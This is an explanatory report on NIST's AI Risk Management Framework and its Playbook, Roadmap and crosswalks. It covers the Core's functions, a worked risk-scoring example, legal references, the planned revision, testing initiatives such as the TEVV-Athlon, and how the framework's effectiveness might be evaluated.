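# The NIST AI RMF Playbook, Roadmap and Crosswalks

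## The framework and its three companion documents

The AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) is a voluntary guide to finding, measuring and handling the risks of artificial intelligence systems. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published version 1.0 on 26 January 2023, for organisations of any size and in any sector that design, develop, deploy or use AI. Its three companions are the Playbook, which suggests practical steps; the Roadmap, which lists work still to do; and the crosswalks, which are tables that pair elements of the framework with related elements of other standards and principles.

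NIST is the measurement agency of the US Department of Commerce, and it produces reference materials, test methods and technical standards. It does not regulate AI and cannot fine a developer or take a product off the market. Its Information Technology Laboratory leads the work on the framework, and NIST describes the laboratory as a "neutral convener" of organisations with differing views.

### Origin in law and drafting

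Congress called for the framework in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020. The act is division E of Public Law 116-283, which Counsel Stack's *FEDERAL · 15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119* dates to 1 January 2021. Most of the rest of that law is the annual defence authorisation. Congress gave NIST two years to develop a risk management framework for trustworthy AI together with public and private organisations. The statute includes the word "voluntary", so Congress, rather than NIST, decided that the framework would be voluntary.

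NIST started with a formal request for information. It then released a concept paper and two drafts for public comment and held three workshops, according to its *Executive Summary* (2023). The process took 18 months and involved more than 240 organisations from industry, universities, civil society and government, according to NIST's online overview page, *AI Risk Management Framework*.

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) takes much of its vocabulary from other sources. It defines an AI system, roughly, as a machine-based system that pursues given objectives by producing outputs, such as predictions or decisions, that affect a real or virtual environment. This definition is adapted from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and an international standard. The definition of "risk" comes from another international standard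 and combines how likely an event is with how large its consequences would be. Those consequences can be good or bad, so the framework also covers the benefits of a system. Using existing terms makes the framework easier to compare with other documents that share them.

NIST wrote a separate framework for AI, despite plenty of existing guidance on software risk, because AI systems raise additional concerns. It points out that the data behind an AI system can change over time, sometimes unexpectedly, and alter how well the system works. It also treats AI systems as "socio-technical", meaning that harm can come from who operates a system, and in what setting, as much as from the code. An organisation that buys a model can therefore face risks that its developer did not encounter.

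### Four functions and 72 subcategories

The practical half of the document is the Core, which has three levels. At the top are four functions: Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. Each function contains categories, and each category contains subcategories. A subcategory states one outcome, a state of affairs that an organisation should be able to point to. The tables in NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) give these totals:

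| Function | What it covers | Categories | Subcategories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Govern | Policies, responsibilities and culture across the whole organisation | 6 | 19 |
| Map | The purpose and setting of a system, and the people it could affect | 5 | 18 |
| Measure | Testing a system and tracking its risks | 4 | 22 |
| Manage | Deciding what to do about the risks, then doing it | 4 | 13 |
| Total | | 19 | 72 |

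The Govern function shows how the levels fit together. It covers an organisation's general arrangements for AI risk. Under its first category, Govern 1, an organisation should have policies, processes and practices that are transparent and effective. The sixth of Govern 1's seven subcategories, Govern 1.6, begins "Mechanisms are in place to inventory AI systems" and adds that the resources for those mechanisms should match the organisation's risk priorities.

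The framework's full entry for Govern 1.6 contains no rule on whether an old statistical model in a spreadsheet belongs in the inventory, no set of fields to fill in, and no job title for the person who keeps it. The other 71 subcategories are about as general, though some are longer.

Suppose a bank wants to buy a credit-scoring model. The bank adds the model to its inventory (Govern 1.6), records what the model is for, who will use it and which laws apply (Map 1.1), and examines the legal and technical risks of relying on another company's software (Map 4.1). NIST expects the Map work to give the bank enough knowledge to make an initial decision on whether to go ahead. If the bank does, staff test the model for bias (Measure 2.11) and plan a response to each high-priority risk, with options that include mitigating, transferring, avoiding or accepting it (Manage 1.3). The bank then documents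 the residual risk to end users and to any organisation that acquires the system from it (Manage 1.4).

Organisations can vary the order in which they use the framework's functions. NIST expects most users to start with Govern, then move to Map, and then to Measure or Manage. It wants them to repeat the process as systems and circumstances change, with Govern applying throughout. An organisation short of staff may also choose to use only some of the categories.

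### The seven trustworthiness characteristics

The aim of all this activity is a trustworthy AI system, and NIST breaks trustworthiness down into seven characteristics:

- Valid and reliable: evidence shows that the system meets the requirements of its intended use, and it goes on performing without failure for a given time under given conditions.
- Safe: under defined conditions, it does not endanger life, health, property or the environment.
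- Secure and resilient: it resists unauthorised access and use, and it can withstand unexpected events or at least degrade gracefully.
- Accountable and transparent: people who deal with the system can get information about it and its outputs, without which nobody can answer for the results.
- Explainable and interpretable: people can find out how the system reached a decision and what the output means in its context.
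- Privacy-enhanced: the design protects values such as anonymity, confidentiality and control over personal information.
- Fair, with harmful bias managed: the organisation deals with bias from institutions and society, from data and algorithms, and from human thinking.

Validity and reliability are the base for the other trustworthiness characteristics, because a system that does not work cannot be trustworthy, however private or secure it is. Accountability and transparency relate to all the other characteristics.

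The list connects to the Core at one point in particular. Measure 2.5 to Measure 2.11 go through the seven characteristics in nearly the same order, one subcategory for each, so an organisation that completes those seven entries has evaluated its system against the whole list. (Measure 2.12, on environmental impact, has no counterpart among the characteristics.)

The list does not rank the characteristics, which can conflict with each other. When data are sparse, for example, techniques that protect privacy can make a model less accurate, which can in turn affect fairness. NIST acknowledges that analysis can show that such a tradeoff exists and how large it is, but not how to settle it. That depends on the values at stake, and NIST asks only that organisations settle it openly and with reasons they can defend.

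### What each companion is for

The Playbook suggests actions for each subcategory of the framework, such as how to build the inventory of AI systems that Govern 1.6 calls for. NIST writes it, with suggestions from users, and first released it alongside the framework in January 2023. The Playbook is part of the Trustworthy and Responsible AI Resource Center, a website NIST has run since 30 March 2023 for putting the framework into practice.

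The Roadmap, also from January 2023, lists activities for filling gaps in the framework. According to a fact sheet (NIST, 2025), NIST could carry them out with companies and public bodies, or those organisations could do so on their own.

The crosswalks are for companies that already follow another standard and want to know how much work they would be repeating. The first ones came out with the framework, and others have followed. NIST writes some of them itself and invites outside organisations to contribute more.

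### What "voluntary" means

No US federal law requires companies in general to use the AI RMF. NIST issues no certificate for it, and the framework has no score or minimum number of subcategories. By contrast, an auditor can certify an organisation against a management system standard such as ISO/IEC 42001. NIST also says that the actions in the Core are not a checklist.

Even with an examiner, the framework would have no common pass mark, because NIST leaves each organisation to set its own risk tolerance, meaning how much risk it is ready to bear in pursuit of its aims, within any limits set by law or its industry. Other outcomes depend on that tolerance. Measure 2.6, for example, includes the condition that a system's residual risk stays within the tolerance the organisation determined under Map 1.5. Two hospitals could therefore test the same diagnostic tool, get the same results and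 reach opposite conclusions, and both could truthfully say they had followed the framework.

There is a reasonable case for letting each organisation set its own risk tolerance. A framework for every sector could hardly set one tolerance for both a film recommender and an air-traffic system, and regulated industries often have their own limits, which NIST tells organisations to follow. But a company's statement that it "uses the NIST framework" carries little information unless one knows which subcategories it applied and what level of risk it decided to accept.

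NIST sets one limit. If a system poses an unacceptable risk, for instance because it is already doing serious harm or could cause a catastrophe, the organisation should safely stop developing and using it until the risk is under control. But the organisation again judges for itself whether the risk is unacceptable, and nobody enforces the advice. NIST concedes that using the framework will not by itself create the right incentives.

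### Laws and orders that refer to the framework

Legislators can encourage use of the framework by writing it into law, as Texas did in its Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, which took effect on 1 January 2026. The act prohibits certain uses of AI, such as developing a system with the intent to discriminate unlawfully, and the state's attorney general enforces it. One defence is available to a defendant that discovers its own violation through an internal review and substantially complies with the most recent version of NIST's Generative AI Profile or another recognised risk management framework for AI.

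The Texas act names a profile, a version of the guidance that NIST adapted to one technology. It does not name the AI RMF on its own, although the AI RMF would very plausibly count as another recognised framework. The act does not mention the Playbook, the Roadmap or the crosswalks. It does not require anyone to adopt the profile, but it gives a company that has done so, and that finds its own mistake, a defence in court. "Substantially complies" is an awkward test for guidance that sets no threshold for compliance, and a court will have to decide how much is enough.

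This kind of legal weight can also be lost. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 referred to the framework by name and report number, and directed the Department of Homeland Security to incorporate it, as appropriate, into safety guidelines for operators of critical infrastructure. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. The framework stayed in place because it is based on the act of Congress.

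### "Super intelligence" and the framework's name

Readers who look for the framework on NIST's website today will find "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in place of "artificial intelligence" or "AI". President Trump signed an executive order on 29 September 2026 that directs federal agencies to make this change in correspondence, websites, reports and policy documents, but not in statutory documents. Giella (2026) explains in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that the order defines the new term through the existing legal definition of artificial intelligence, so it includes even ordinary spam filters. By contrast, the technology industry usually uses the term for machines that surpass human ability.

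NIST began using the new term immediately. By 30 September it had renamed its laboratory's AI programme the "ITL SI Program" and announced on the programme's page that it was updating its communications as the order directed. In early November it published a report titled *NIST Workshop on SI Incident Management*.

The framework had kept its name as of 30 September 2026. The programme's page still gave the "NIST AI RMF Team" as a contact, and NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017), a topic page that NIST retitled and updated that day, still listed the "AI Risk Management Framework". The order does not require a change to version 1.0, because agencies need not alter documents they have already issued, according to *The government stops saying AI* (2026) on Inside the Suits, a site that tracks such promises and deadlines. NIST is revising the framework, however, and the order would presumably apply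 to the new version's title. If NIST also renamed the Generative AI Profile, the Texas act would refer to the "most recent version" of a document that no longer had the title given in the statute.

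## The Playbook: its entries, use and upkeep

The Playbook has an entry for each of the framework's 72 subcategories, and the entries share one layout. NIST explains the subcategory under the heading "About", then lists suggested actions, questions for an organisation to answer in its records, outside resources on transparency, and references for further reading. Govern 1.3 is a useful example because it contains a formula for scoring risk.

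### Inside an entry: Govern 1.3

The outcome in Govern 1.3 is that an organisation has a process for deciding how much risk management a system needs, given the organisation's risk tolerance. The "About" text in NIST's *Govern*, the web page with all the entries for that function, starts from the point that every organisation has limited resources and should spend them on the most serious risks. To find those, the organisation estimates how bad an event would be and how likely it is, then combines the two:

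risk ≈ impact × likelihood

NIST deliberately keeps the formula loose and also accepts a "qualitative combination", such as a judgement that a severe but unlikely harm counts as "medium". The organisation then places the result on a scale, which can be as simple as red, amber and green or be based on simulations or econometric models.

The entry has five suggested actions. An organisation should set policies for:

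- measuring a system's potential impacts, for example through regular impact assessments
- measuring how likely those impacts are, and how large
- choosing the scales for the assessment
- combining impact and likelihood into an overall measure of risk
- rating all its AI systems on the same scale, while recognising that risk levels and tolerance can change over a system's life.

All five begin with the words "Establish policies". An organisation that carries them out has rules for scoring risks but has not yet scored any.

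Two of the three questions that follow are about how performance metrics and assessments of security and privacy are used in decisions about risk tolerance. The other is about which policies keep the use of a system within that tolerance. The only transparency resource is an AI accountability framework from the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress.

Three of the entry's four references come from banking and finance, including the Federal Reserve's 2011 guidance on the risks of using models. That explains much of the entry's vocabulary. Harm may be harder to measure in other fields, because a bank can usually express a bad loan in dollars, but there is no obvious unit for a wrongful arrest or a missed diagnosis.

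In the entry, NIST confusingly writes that risk tolerances range "from negligible to critical", although those words describe the size of a risk rather than how much of it an organisation will accept. The entry for Map 1.5 is clearer. It sets an upper limit on tolerance, and an organisation does not deploy a system whose risk exceeds that limit.

### A worked risk score

Suppose a company sells software that sorts patients' messages to a clinic by urgency. The company and its numbers are invented. It rates each risk's impact from 1 (a nuisance) to 5 (death or permanent injury) and its likelihood from 1 to 5, where 3 means the error occurs in 0.1% to 1% of cases and 4 means 1% to 10%. It multiplies the two ratings to get a score from 1 to 25, and decides not to sell the product if any risk scores above 10.

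The company tests the software on 2,000 urgent messages, and the software marks 30 of them as routine. That is 1.5%, or level 4. A patient with a misfiled message might wait until the next day, so the company rates the impact at 5. The score is 5 × 4 = 20, twice the tolerance.

Under Manage 1.2, the company ranks its risks. The misfiled urgent messages come first, followed by the risk that an outsider could read the messages (4 × 2 = 8) and the risk that the software could waste a nurse's time by marking routine messages as urgent (1 × 5 = 5). Manage 1.2 also lets an organisation set priorities by available resources or methods, so the company could justify fixing a smaller risk early if the fix needed few resources.

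Manage 1.3 covers how to respond to the risk. The company could avoid the risk by dropping the product, or transfer part of it through insurance, but insurance would not shorten the delay for patients. It cannot accept a score of 20 without breaking its own rule. It chooses to mitigate the risk with two changes. The software now marks as urgent any message that mentions chest pain or certain other symptoms, and each clinic must have a nurse read every "routine" message within an hour.

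In a second test, the software misfiles 3 urgent messages out of 2,000, or 0.15%, which is level 3. The longest delay is now an hour, so the company lowers the impact to 3. The new score is 3 × 3 = 9, just inside the tolerance.

Manage 1.4 covers the risk that remains. The company records that it has accepted a residual risk of 9 and tells the clinics that the software still misfiles some urgent messages. NIST also suggests passing on the requirements for safe operation, known limitations and warning labels. The most important requirement here is the nurse's check, because a clinic that skips it faces a much higher risk than the company recorded.

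| Step | What the Playbook contains | What the company had to supply |
|---|---|---|
| Rate the impact | Advice to carry out impact assessments | Five levels, and the ratings of 5 and then 3 |
| Rate the likelihood | Advice to set a policy for measuring it | The percentage bands and the test results |
| Combine them | Multiplication or a qualitative method | The choice of multiplication |
| Compare with the tolerance | Advice to set a maximum | The limit of 10 |
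| Document what remains | Advice to record and disclose it | The residual score of 9 and the instructions to clinics |

The company supplied every number, and small changes would reverse the result. It could not sell the product if its tolerance were 8, or if it had lowered the impact only to 4, because the score would then be 12. A company that wanted a sale would be tempted to choose an impact of 3. NIST addresses that temptation with two sensible but optional measures. It suggests in Govern 2.1 that different managers run development and testing, and the text of Map 1.5 keeps decisions to deploy independent of anyone's financial or reputational interests.

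The arithmetic also has weaknesses. When the error rate fell by 90%, the likelihood rating fell only from 4 to 3. A frequent nuisance (1 × 5) gets the same score as a very rare death (5 × 1). NIST does not warn about either problem under Govern 1.3, although it warns under Measure 2.13 that organisations can oversimplify or game their measurements.

Manage 1.4 defines residual risk as "the sum of all unmitigated risks", which needs similar care. The company's three remaining scores add up to 22, which would look like a red alert on a scale meant for single risks. A list of the separate risks would be more useful to a clinic.

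### Too many actions, or too general?

One could object that the Playbook contains too many actions and that most are too general to help. The PDF edition has just over 200 pages. Govern 1, one of 19 categories, has seven entries containing 45 suggested actions, not counting the points nested under them. Some actions are very short, such as "Establish opt-out mechanisms" under Govern 1.5, which does not specify who may opt out, of what, or what happens to them afterwards.

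NIST replies that nobody should try to do everything. It invites organisations to borrow as many or as few suggestions as suit them, and describes the Playbook as neither a checklist nor a series of steps. NIST's *Playbook FAQ* adds that the suggestions are "specific but not too granular" so that they do not become prescriptive. The repetition is also deliberate, because NIST wants each category to make sense alone, so that a reader who needs only Map 1 does not have to search through the rest.

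The Playbook's 200 pages are no burden to someone who needs only a few of them, but that reader still has to work out which ones. The entries are little help with this because they list actions without ranking them by importance or cost. They do occasionally include a hint for small firms. Under Govern 1.5, for instance, NIST notes that organisations without a full governance programme can use incident response plans to deal with failures and misuse.

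The Playbook fills some of the gaps in the framework with specific advice, but remains general elsewhere. For Govern 1.6, on the inventory of AI systems, NIST suggests that an organisation include all its models, or at least the high-risk ones, name a person or team to maintain the inventory, and record details such as links to source code and contact information. The entry for Govern 1.4 lists 13 subjects to document, including the business justification and the training data. Both entries are specific enough for a compliance officer to turn into forms quickly.

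Govern 1.3 is much less helpful. It has no example, and NIST's wish to avoid being prescriptive does not explain why, since NIST could have included a sample scale with a worked case and labelled it optional.

### Selections and additions

Others have made shorter selections. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a US advocacy group, has condensed the Playbook into lists of actions. In 2025, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, published a profile for general-purpose AI, meaning models with many different uses. They mark the steps they consider most valuable, including setting risk-tolerance thresholds under Map 1.5. Such a selection gives readers the ranking that the Playbook lacks, but it reflects its makers' priorities, and a developer of large models would need a different list from a town council buying a chatbot.

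NIST published a further set of actions in its Generative AI Profile, NIST AI 600-1, on 26 July 2024. The profile covers systems that produce text, images and other content. It describes 12 risks and suggests just over 200 actions, grouped under the framework's subcategories. Each action has its own identifier, such as GV-1.1-001 for the first action under Govern 1.1. The Playbook's actions have no such identifiers, so an auditor or a contract can cite an action in the profile much more precisely.

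The profile began with President Biden's Executive Order 14110, which called for a generative AI companion to the framework. Its actions mostly cover the four subjects that a public working group advising NIST concentrated on: governance, the origin of content, testing before deployment, and the disclosure of incidents. A company with a generative product therefore cannot treat the profile as a complete replacement for the Playbook, and using both means working with two long lists.

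There is less information about how organisations use this advice. NIST refers readers to a page of use cases from organisations that use or build on the framework. These can show that the guidance is workable, but not how many organisations have tried it, which suggestions they left out, or whether their systems caused less harm as a result, because organisations with a poor experience have little reason to submit a use case.

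### Editions since 2022

NIST released the first draft of the Playbook in August 2022, alongside the second draft of the framework. This Playbook draft covered only the Govern and Map functions, and NIST hosted it temporarily on the web-hosting service GitHub Pages. The first round of comments closed on 29 September. An edition covering all four functions followed in January 2023, and on 30 March 2023 NIST announced what it called the first complete version, with options to filter the suggestions.

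NIST has described the schedule for later updates in several ways. In its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2023), NIST said it planned to update the Playbook "frequently". On the Playbook's website, it promises updates about twice a year, and in the FAQ it promises to review comments on the same schedule. On the Playbook's page on the agency's main site (NIST, 2022, last updated in February 2025), it says only that updates will come "as needed".

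At two updates a year, NIST would have released about seven between March 2023 and December 2026, but the page on the main site mentions no edition after March 2023. NIST may have made small corrections online without announcing them, but the text shows few signs of upkeep. Several references in the Govern entries have access dates from the first week of January 2023. The FAQ still describes the framework as "currently in draft" and the Resource Center that hosts it as "forthcoming". The last two of the four questions in Govern 1.1 nearly repeat the first two.

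Much of the advice still applies, since a company needs an inventory and a named person in charge whatever kind of model it runs. The reading lists are more dated because they predate most companies' use of generative models and autonomous software agents. NIST covered generative AI in a separate profile instead of rewriting the entries.

### The revision of the framework

According to a notice on every page of the online Playbook, NIST is updating AI RMF 1.0 and will update the Playbook afterwards. The notice gives no date, and no revised framework had appeared as of early December 2026.

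The revision stems from the White House's AI Action Plan, a list of recommended policies for federal agencies published on 23 July 2025. The plan recommends that NIST revise the framework "to eliminate references to misinformation, Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion, and climate change", as reproduced in AGORA, an online archive of AI policy documents (*2025 AI Action Plan*, 2025). NIST describes this recommendation as a task it has been given.

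Diversity, equity and inclusion is the easiest of the three subjects to find in the current Playbook. The phrase appears in the title outcome of Govern 3, and the suggested actions under Govern 3.1 include hiring practices that lead to "demographic and domain expertise diversity". Under Map 1.2, NIST suggests checking that teams include people of different demographic backgrounds and documenting who is on them. The subject also appears in entries mainly about other topics, such as Manage 2.1, on resources, where NIST recommends outside experts for organisations whose staff lack diversity.

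The entry closest to climate change is Measure 2.12, on environmental impact. The copy on myctrl.tools, a third-party website, includes actions to track a system's energy use, water use and greenhouse gas emissions. The plan does not specify whether a reference to water use counts as a reference to climate change.

Misinformation features more obviously in the Generative AI Profile, where one of the 12 risks, "information integrity", includes large-scale misinformation campaigns. The plan mentions only the framework, so it is unclear whether NIST should also change the profile.

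The White House bases its case on free speech. The plan says that developers should build AI systems with freedom of expression in mind and that government policy should not interfere with that aim. It also says that the AI federal agencies buy should reflect truth "rather than social engineering agendas". *Trump's Plan for AI*, an analysis by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes this part of the plan as an attempt to combat perceived ideological bias. On this view, a government agency should not encourage developers to treat some lawful speech as a risk, even in voluntary guidance, because companies may follow the advice to stay on good terms with the government.

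Supporters could also find some help in the Playbook. NIST warns under Govern 1.1 that some methods of reducing bias rely on demographic information and could conflict with laws against intentional discrimination. Hiring with demographic aims can raise a similar legal problem.

The argument against the change is that these entries are about finding faults in AI systems. Under Map 1.2, NIST argues that a diverse team's benefit comes from how the group behaves and does not depend on individual members' beliefs. People with different backgrounds are more likely to state their assumptions openly, and so notice problems.

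One experiment on the reading list for Govern 3.1 offers partial and fairly modest support for mixed teams. In *Biased Programmers? Or Biased Data?*, Cowgill and colleagues (2020) had about 400 engineers build algorithms to predict people's performance in mathematics. They found no evidence that women or members of minorities wrote less biased code. But engineers from the same demographic group tended to make similar errors, so combining predictions across groups improved the results.

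The free-speech argument is strongest on misinformation, where a developer's decision about what counts as false can affect what users are able to read or write. It barely applies to Measure 2.12, because recording how much electricity a data centre uses restricts nobody's speech. A different argument, that environmental policy is not NIST's business, might justify removing that entry, but the plan does not contain that argument.

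Organisations can keep using the present Playbook in the meantime, and their existing records remain useful when NIST changes a web page. They would be wise to keep a dated copy of the entries they rely on. The framework and its companions share a generation number that changes only with a major revision, so a company that cites "the Playbook" without a date may later find it hard to show which advice it followed.

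## The Roadmap: ten priorities and what has been done about each

The Roadmap lists ten subjects on which the framework needs more research, guidance or examples. It gives no deadlines or budgets and names no office or partner as responsible for any priority. NIST's share of the work "will depend in part on resources available". Anyone can email NIST to comment on the list or take on part of it.

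NIST commits more firmly to some priorities than to others. It "will work" with others on testing methods and risk tolerances, but only "intends to investigate" tradeoffs and human-AI teaming. It encourages organisations to write profiles, and it assigns nobody to write case studies.

NIST expected the list to change as AI developed, but the online copy still describes ISO/IEC 42001 as a draft. The final version came out in December 2023.

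### Related work on each priority

Two 2026 NIST documents share subjects with the Roadmap but may not be responses to it. *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (NIST, 2026) presents a draft testing method and ties it to the AI RMF. *Concept Note* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026) proposes an AI RMF profile for critical infrastructure. NIST does not mention the Roadmap in the TEVV-Athlon announcement or in the concept note.

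Other work merely fits one of the headings. *Enterprise Impact of Information and Communications Technology Risk* (Witte, 2026), a NIST draft, covers risk across all of an organisation's technology. *A Possible Approach for Evaluating AI Standards Development* (Lane, 2026), a report written under an agreement with NIST, is about standards rather than the AI RMF. NIST lists two reports on explainability among the framework's resources, but both predate the Roadmap. It also released a video explainer on the same day as the Roadmap, and in April 2026 it hosted a technical webinar on measuring what AI agents do.

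| Priority | Gap | Related NIST work |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Standards and crosswalks | Users of other standards need to see where they overlap with the framework | Crosswalks; drafts of new standards |
| 2. TEVV | Organisations need shared methods for measuring risk and trustworthiness | The TEVV-Athlon and other drafts |
| 3. Profiles | A general framework leaves each sector to work out the details | The Generative AI Profile; the critical infrastructure concept note |
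| 4. Tradeoffs | Organisations have no systematic way to settle conflicts between trustworthiness characteristics | A plan, in the concept note, to cover trade-offs between AI techniques |
| 5. Effectiveness | Users need to know whether the framework works | Lane's report on evaluating standards |
| 6. Case studies | Newcomers need to know the cost, the time and the likely problems | A web page of use cases |
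| 7. Human-AI teaming | It is unclear how people and AI should share work so as to reduce harm | An appendix on human-AI interaction in AI RMF 1.0 itself |
| 8. Explainability | Research on explanations needs a closer connection to risk management | The two earlier reports |
| 9. Risk tolerances | Organisations must set a tolerance but have no agreed method | Witte's draft |
| 10. Tutorials | People from many disciplines now work on AI risk | The video explainer; webinars |

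Some of these matches are weak. For example, a power company's choice between two AI techniques is a different problem from the conflict between privacy and accuracy that the Roadmap addresses. The draft on technology risk is also a limited match. NIST's *Revision Now Available for Public Comment* (2026) describes the aim as expressing risks in financial, mission and reputational terms, so that executives can compare them with other enterprise risks. Those terms suit a company's own losses better than harm to a patient or a rejected job applicant.

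### Standards and the Zero Drafts pilot

International standards bodies work by consensus, which takes time, and many of the people a standard will affect never join a committee. NIST announced its Zero Drafts pilot in March 2025 to speed up the work and widen participation. In the pilot, NIST gathers views on a topic, writes a thorough preliminary text, revises it after further comments, and offers the result to a standards body as a starting point.

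According to NIST, the first two topics were TEVV and the documentation of AI models and datasets. The documentation text came out first, in July 2026. It contains templates for describing datasets and models consistently, according to the American National Standards Institute's notice *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial “Zero Draft” for AI Documentation* (2026). The templates could be most useful to small organisations that cannot afford to design their own. NIST took comments until 16 September.

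NIST published an outline for a TEVV standard in 2025. It plans to send the finished draft to INCITS/AI, a US standards committee, which could propose it to SC 42, the joint ISO/IEC committee on AI. If SC 42 accepts it, NIST does not expect to maintain the text and will have no more influence than a typical contributor. The final standard could therefore differ a good deal from NIST's draft and from the AI RMF, and NIST might then need a crosswalk between the AI RMF and the standard.

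### Testing and the TEVV-Athlon

The TEVV-Athlon (NIST AI 200-2) is a method for designing an assessment around one organisation's aims. It is meant for anything from a simple statistical model to a system of AI agents. An assessment consists of "Events" and "Tools", which produce data on "Blocks" related to what the organisation wants to measure. NIST opened the draft for comment from 7 August to 6 October 2026.

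Marks (2026), in *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist*, describes four stages. The company from the Playbook example, whose software sorts patients' messages by urgency, might go through them like this:

1. Articulate and organise: the company states what it needs to know, such as whether urgent messages reach a nurse within an hour.
2. Define and construct: it decides to measure the error rate and the longest delay, and prepares the tests.
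3. Apply and measure: it runs the tests on stored messages and then in a working clinic.
4. Synthesise and interrogate: it works out what the results prove. If all the test messages were in English, for instance, it still knows little about errors in Spanish.

NIST does not set a list of tests that every system must pass. Marks, a consultant on risk and compliance, welcomes this because organisations can become very good at completing assessments without assessing the right risk. He also reports that NIST warns in the draft about Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to stop being useful once people treat it as a target. For example, a developer can tune a system to a benchmark without improving it in real use.

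This flexibility makes comparison harder. Two vendors could each design a sound TEVV-Athlon and give a hospital results that it cannot compare. The Roadmap promised "standardized methodologies", but the TEVV-Athlon standardises only how an organisation designs its tests. Its purpose is also very close to that of the planned TEVV standard, which NIST describes as an overarching framework for designing suitable tests, so a company could reasonably ask which to follow.

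NIST has other testing work that is more specific:

- NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduces a draft on testing language models and agents with automated benchmarks. The comment period ended on 31 March 2026.
- Kelley (2026), in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*, reports on a service that uses exclusive data to grade models in selected areas.
- NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), from 24 November, seeks comments on a draft about measuring uplift, meaning how much AI improves what people can do.
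- In a pilot called ARIA 0.1, NIST combined data from expert annotators and human testers. This is the closest of the four to the "socio-technical" testing that the Roadmap calls for.

### A profile for critical infrastructure

Sheh and Stanley's concept note, dated 7 April 2026, announces the start of work on a profile for critical infrastructure operators. The profile would point operators to particular risk management practices and help them explain their requirements to developers and suppliers.

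Infrastructure has needs that a general framework can easily miss. Much of the equipment is old and spread over large areas, and a fault can cause physical damage. Sheh and Stanley therefore emphasise predictable behaviour, resistance to attack and safe failure. One of their examples is an AI system that optimises operations, degrades gradually instead of failing suddenly in bad conditions, and alerts a human supervisor. Another is a robot or vehicle with redundant safety systems.

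The note contains no schedule and no suggested actions yet. The accompanying web page, NIST's *Concept Note*, invites operators and suppliers to join a mailing list and a forthcoming Slack channel.

The Roadmap describes profiles as a main way for organisations to share real examples of how they use the framework. The Generative AI Profile and the planned infrastructure profile are instead further guidance from NIST. They make the framework more specific but do not show how well it has worked for any organisation.

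### Measuring whether the framework works

NIST promised in two places to evaluate the framework's effectiveness. In the Roadmap, it said it would work with users and experts in programme evaluation on ways to collect and share lessons that would contribute to revisions of AI RMF 1.0. NIST's *Effectiveness of the AI RMF* (2023), a section of the framework, also promises ways to measure "bottom-line improvements" in the trustworthiness of AI systems. NIST intended to share the results broadly.

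A web search found no evaluation of the framework.

The same section lists nine benefits that users can expect, including better processes, clearer decisions on whether to deploy a system, a stronger risk culture and more capacity for testing. The list does not include fewer harmful errors or fewer injured people. An organisation could in principle gain all nine benefits while its systems did as much damage as before. Better processes plausibly reduce harm, but an evaluation would need to test that.

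#### What evidence would be needed

Lane's January 2026 report is about standards from formal standards bodies. Nobody has yet applied its approach to such standards, but it is well established in fields such as medicine and development economics, and it would also suit the AI RMF. The central idea is the counterfactual, which is what would have happened without the intervention. Evaluators cannot observe this, so they estimate it from a comparison group.

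Suppose that a group of lenders adopts the framework. Before adoption, their software wrongly rejects 50 of every 1,000 qualified applicants, and a year later it rejects 30. The framework seems to have prevented 20 errors. But at similar lenders that did not adopt it, the figure falls from 50 to 38 over the same year, because the software improved everywhere. A method called difference-in-differences subtracts that general improvement:

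effect = (30 − 50) − (38 − 50) = −8

On these invented figures, the framework prevented 8 errors per 1,000 applicants instead of 20. The result holds only if both groups would have improved at the same rate without the framework. That is doubtful for a voluntary framework, since the lenders that choose it may be more careful or have more money. Lane calls this problem self-selection and recommends comparing groups that differ only because of some outside factor.

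Texas might provide such a factor. Since January 2026, a state act has given companies there a legal reason to adopt the Generative AI Profile, and companies in some other states have no such reason. But the act also prohibits certain uses of AI, so evaluators would struggle to separate the effect of the profile from that of the prohibitions.

Harm is also hard to count. NIST encourages organisations to look for errors and record them, so a company that follows the framework well may report more incidents than a careless competitor. Evaluators would need to test both companies' systems in the same way rather than rely on the companies' own records.

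Lane advises evaluators to start collecting data before an intervention begins. It is too late to do that for version 1.0, but as of December 2026 NIST could still do it for the revision by recording error rates and current practices at a sample of companies before release. That would make the new version much easier to evaluate. Full evaluations, especially randomised trials, can be expensive, but Lane notes that studies using existing data can be quite cheap.

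#### What the maturity model measures

A maturity model is a scale for judging how far an organisation has developed a capability. *Evolving AI Risk Management* (Dotan, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, 2024) presents one based on the AI RMF. Its questionnaire has 60 statements, grouped into nine topics, which together cover all the framework's subcategories. A typical statement is "We regularly evaluate and document bias and fairness issues related to our AI systems". Evaluators can score every statement or only the nine topics, and they skip statements that do not yet apply to a system under development.

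They judge each item as low, medium or high on three measures:

- coverage, or how many of the relevant activities the organisation carries out
- robustness, which includes whether the work is regular, systematic and properly funded
- input diversity, or how wide a range of people inside and outside the organisation contribute.

Low is worth one point, medium two and high three. The total determines a score from 1 to 5:

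| Total points | 3 | 4–5 | 6–7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |

Suppose the message-sorting company tests for security problems but not for bias (medium coverage, 2 points). It tests every month under a well-funded company policy (high robustness, 3 points) but consults only its own engineers (low input diversity, 1 point). The total of 6 points gives the company a score of 3 for measuring its potential negative impacts. It would get the same score whether the software misfiled 30 urgent messages out of 2,000 or only 3.

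Dotan and colleagues made this choice deliberately. They argue that the meaning of a concept such as fairness depends on the setting, so organisations should decide how to measure it, and that companies can game direct measures of harm too. Both points are fair, but a high score for good process is still not evidence of less harm. Dotan and colleagues acknowledge that a company could score well and still perform poorly.

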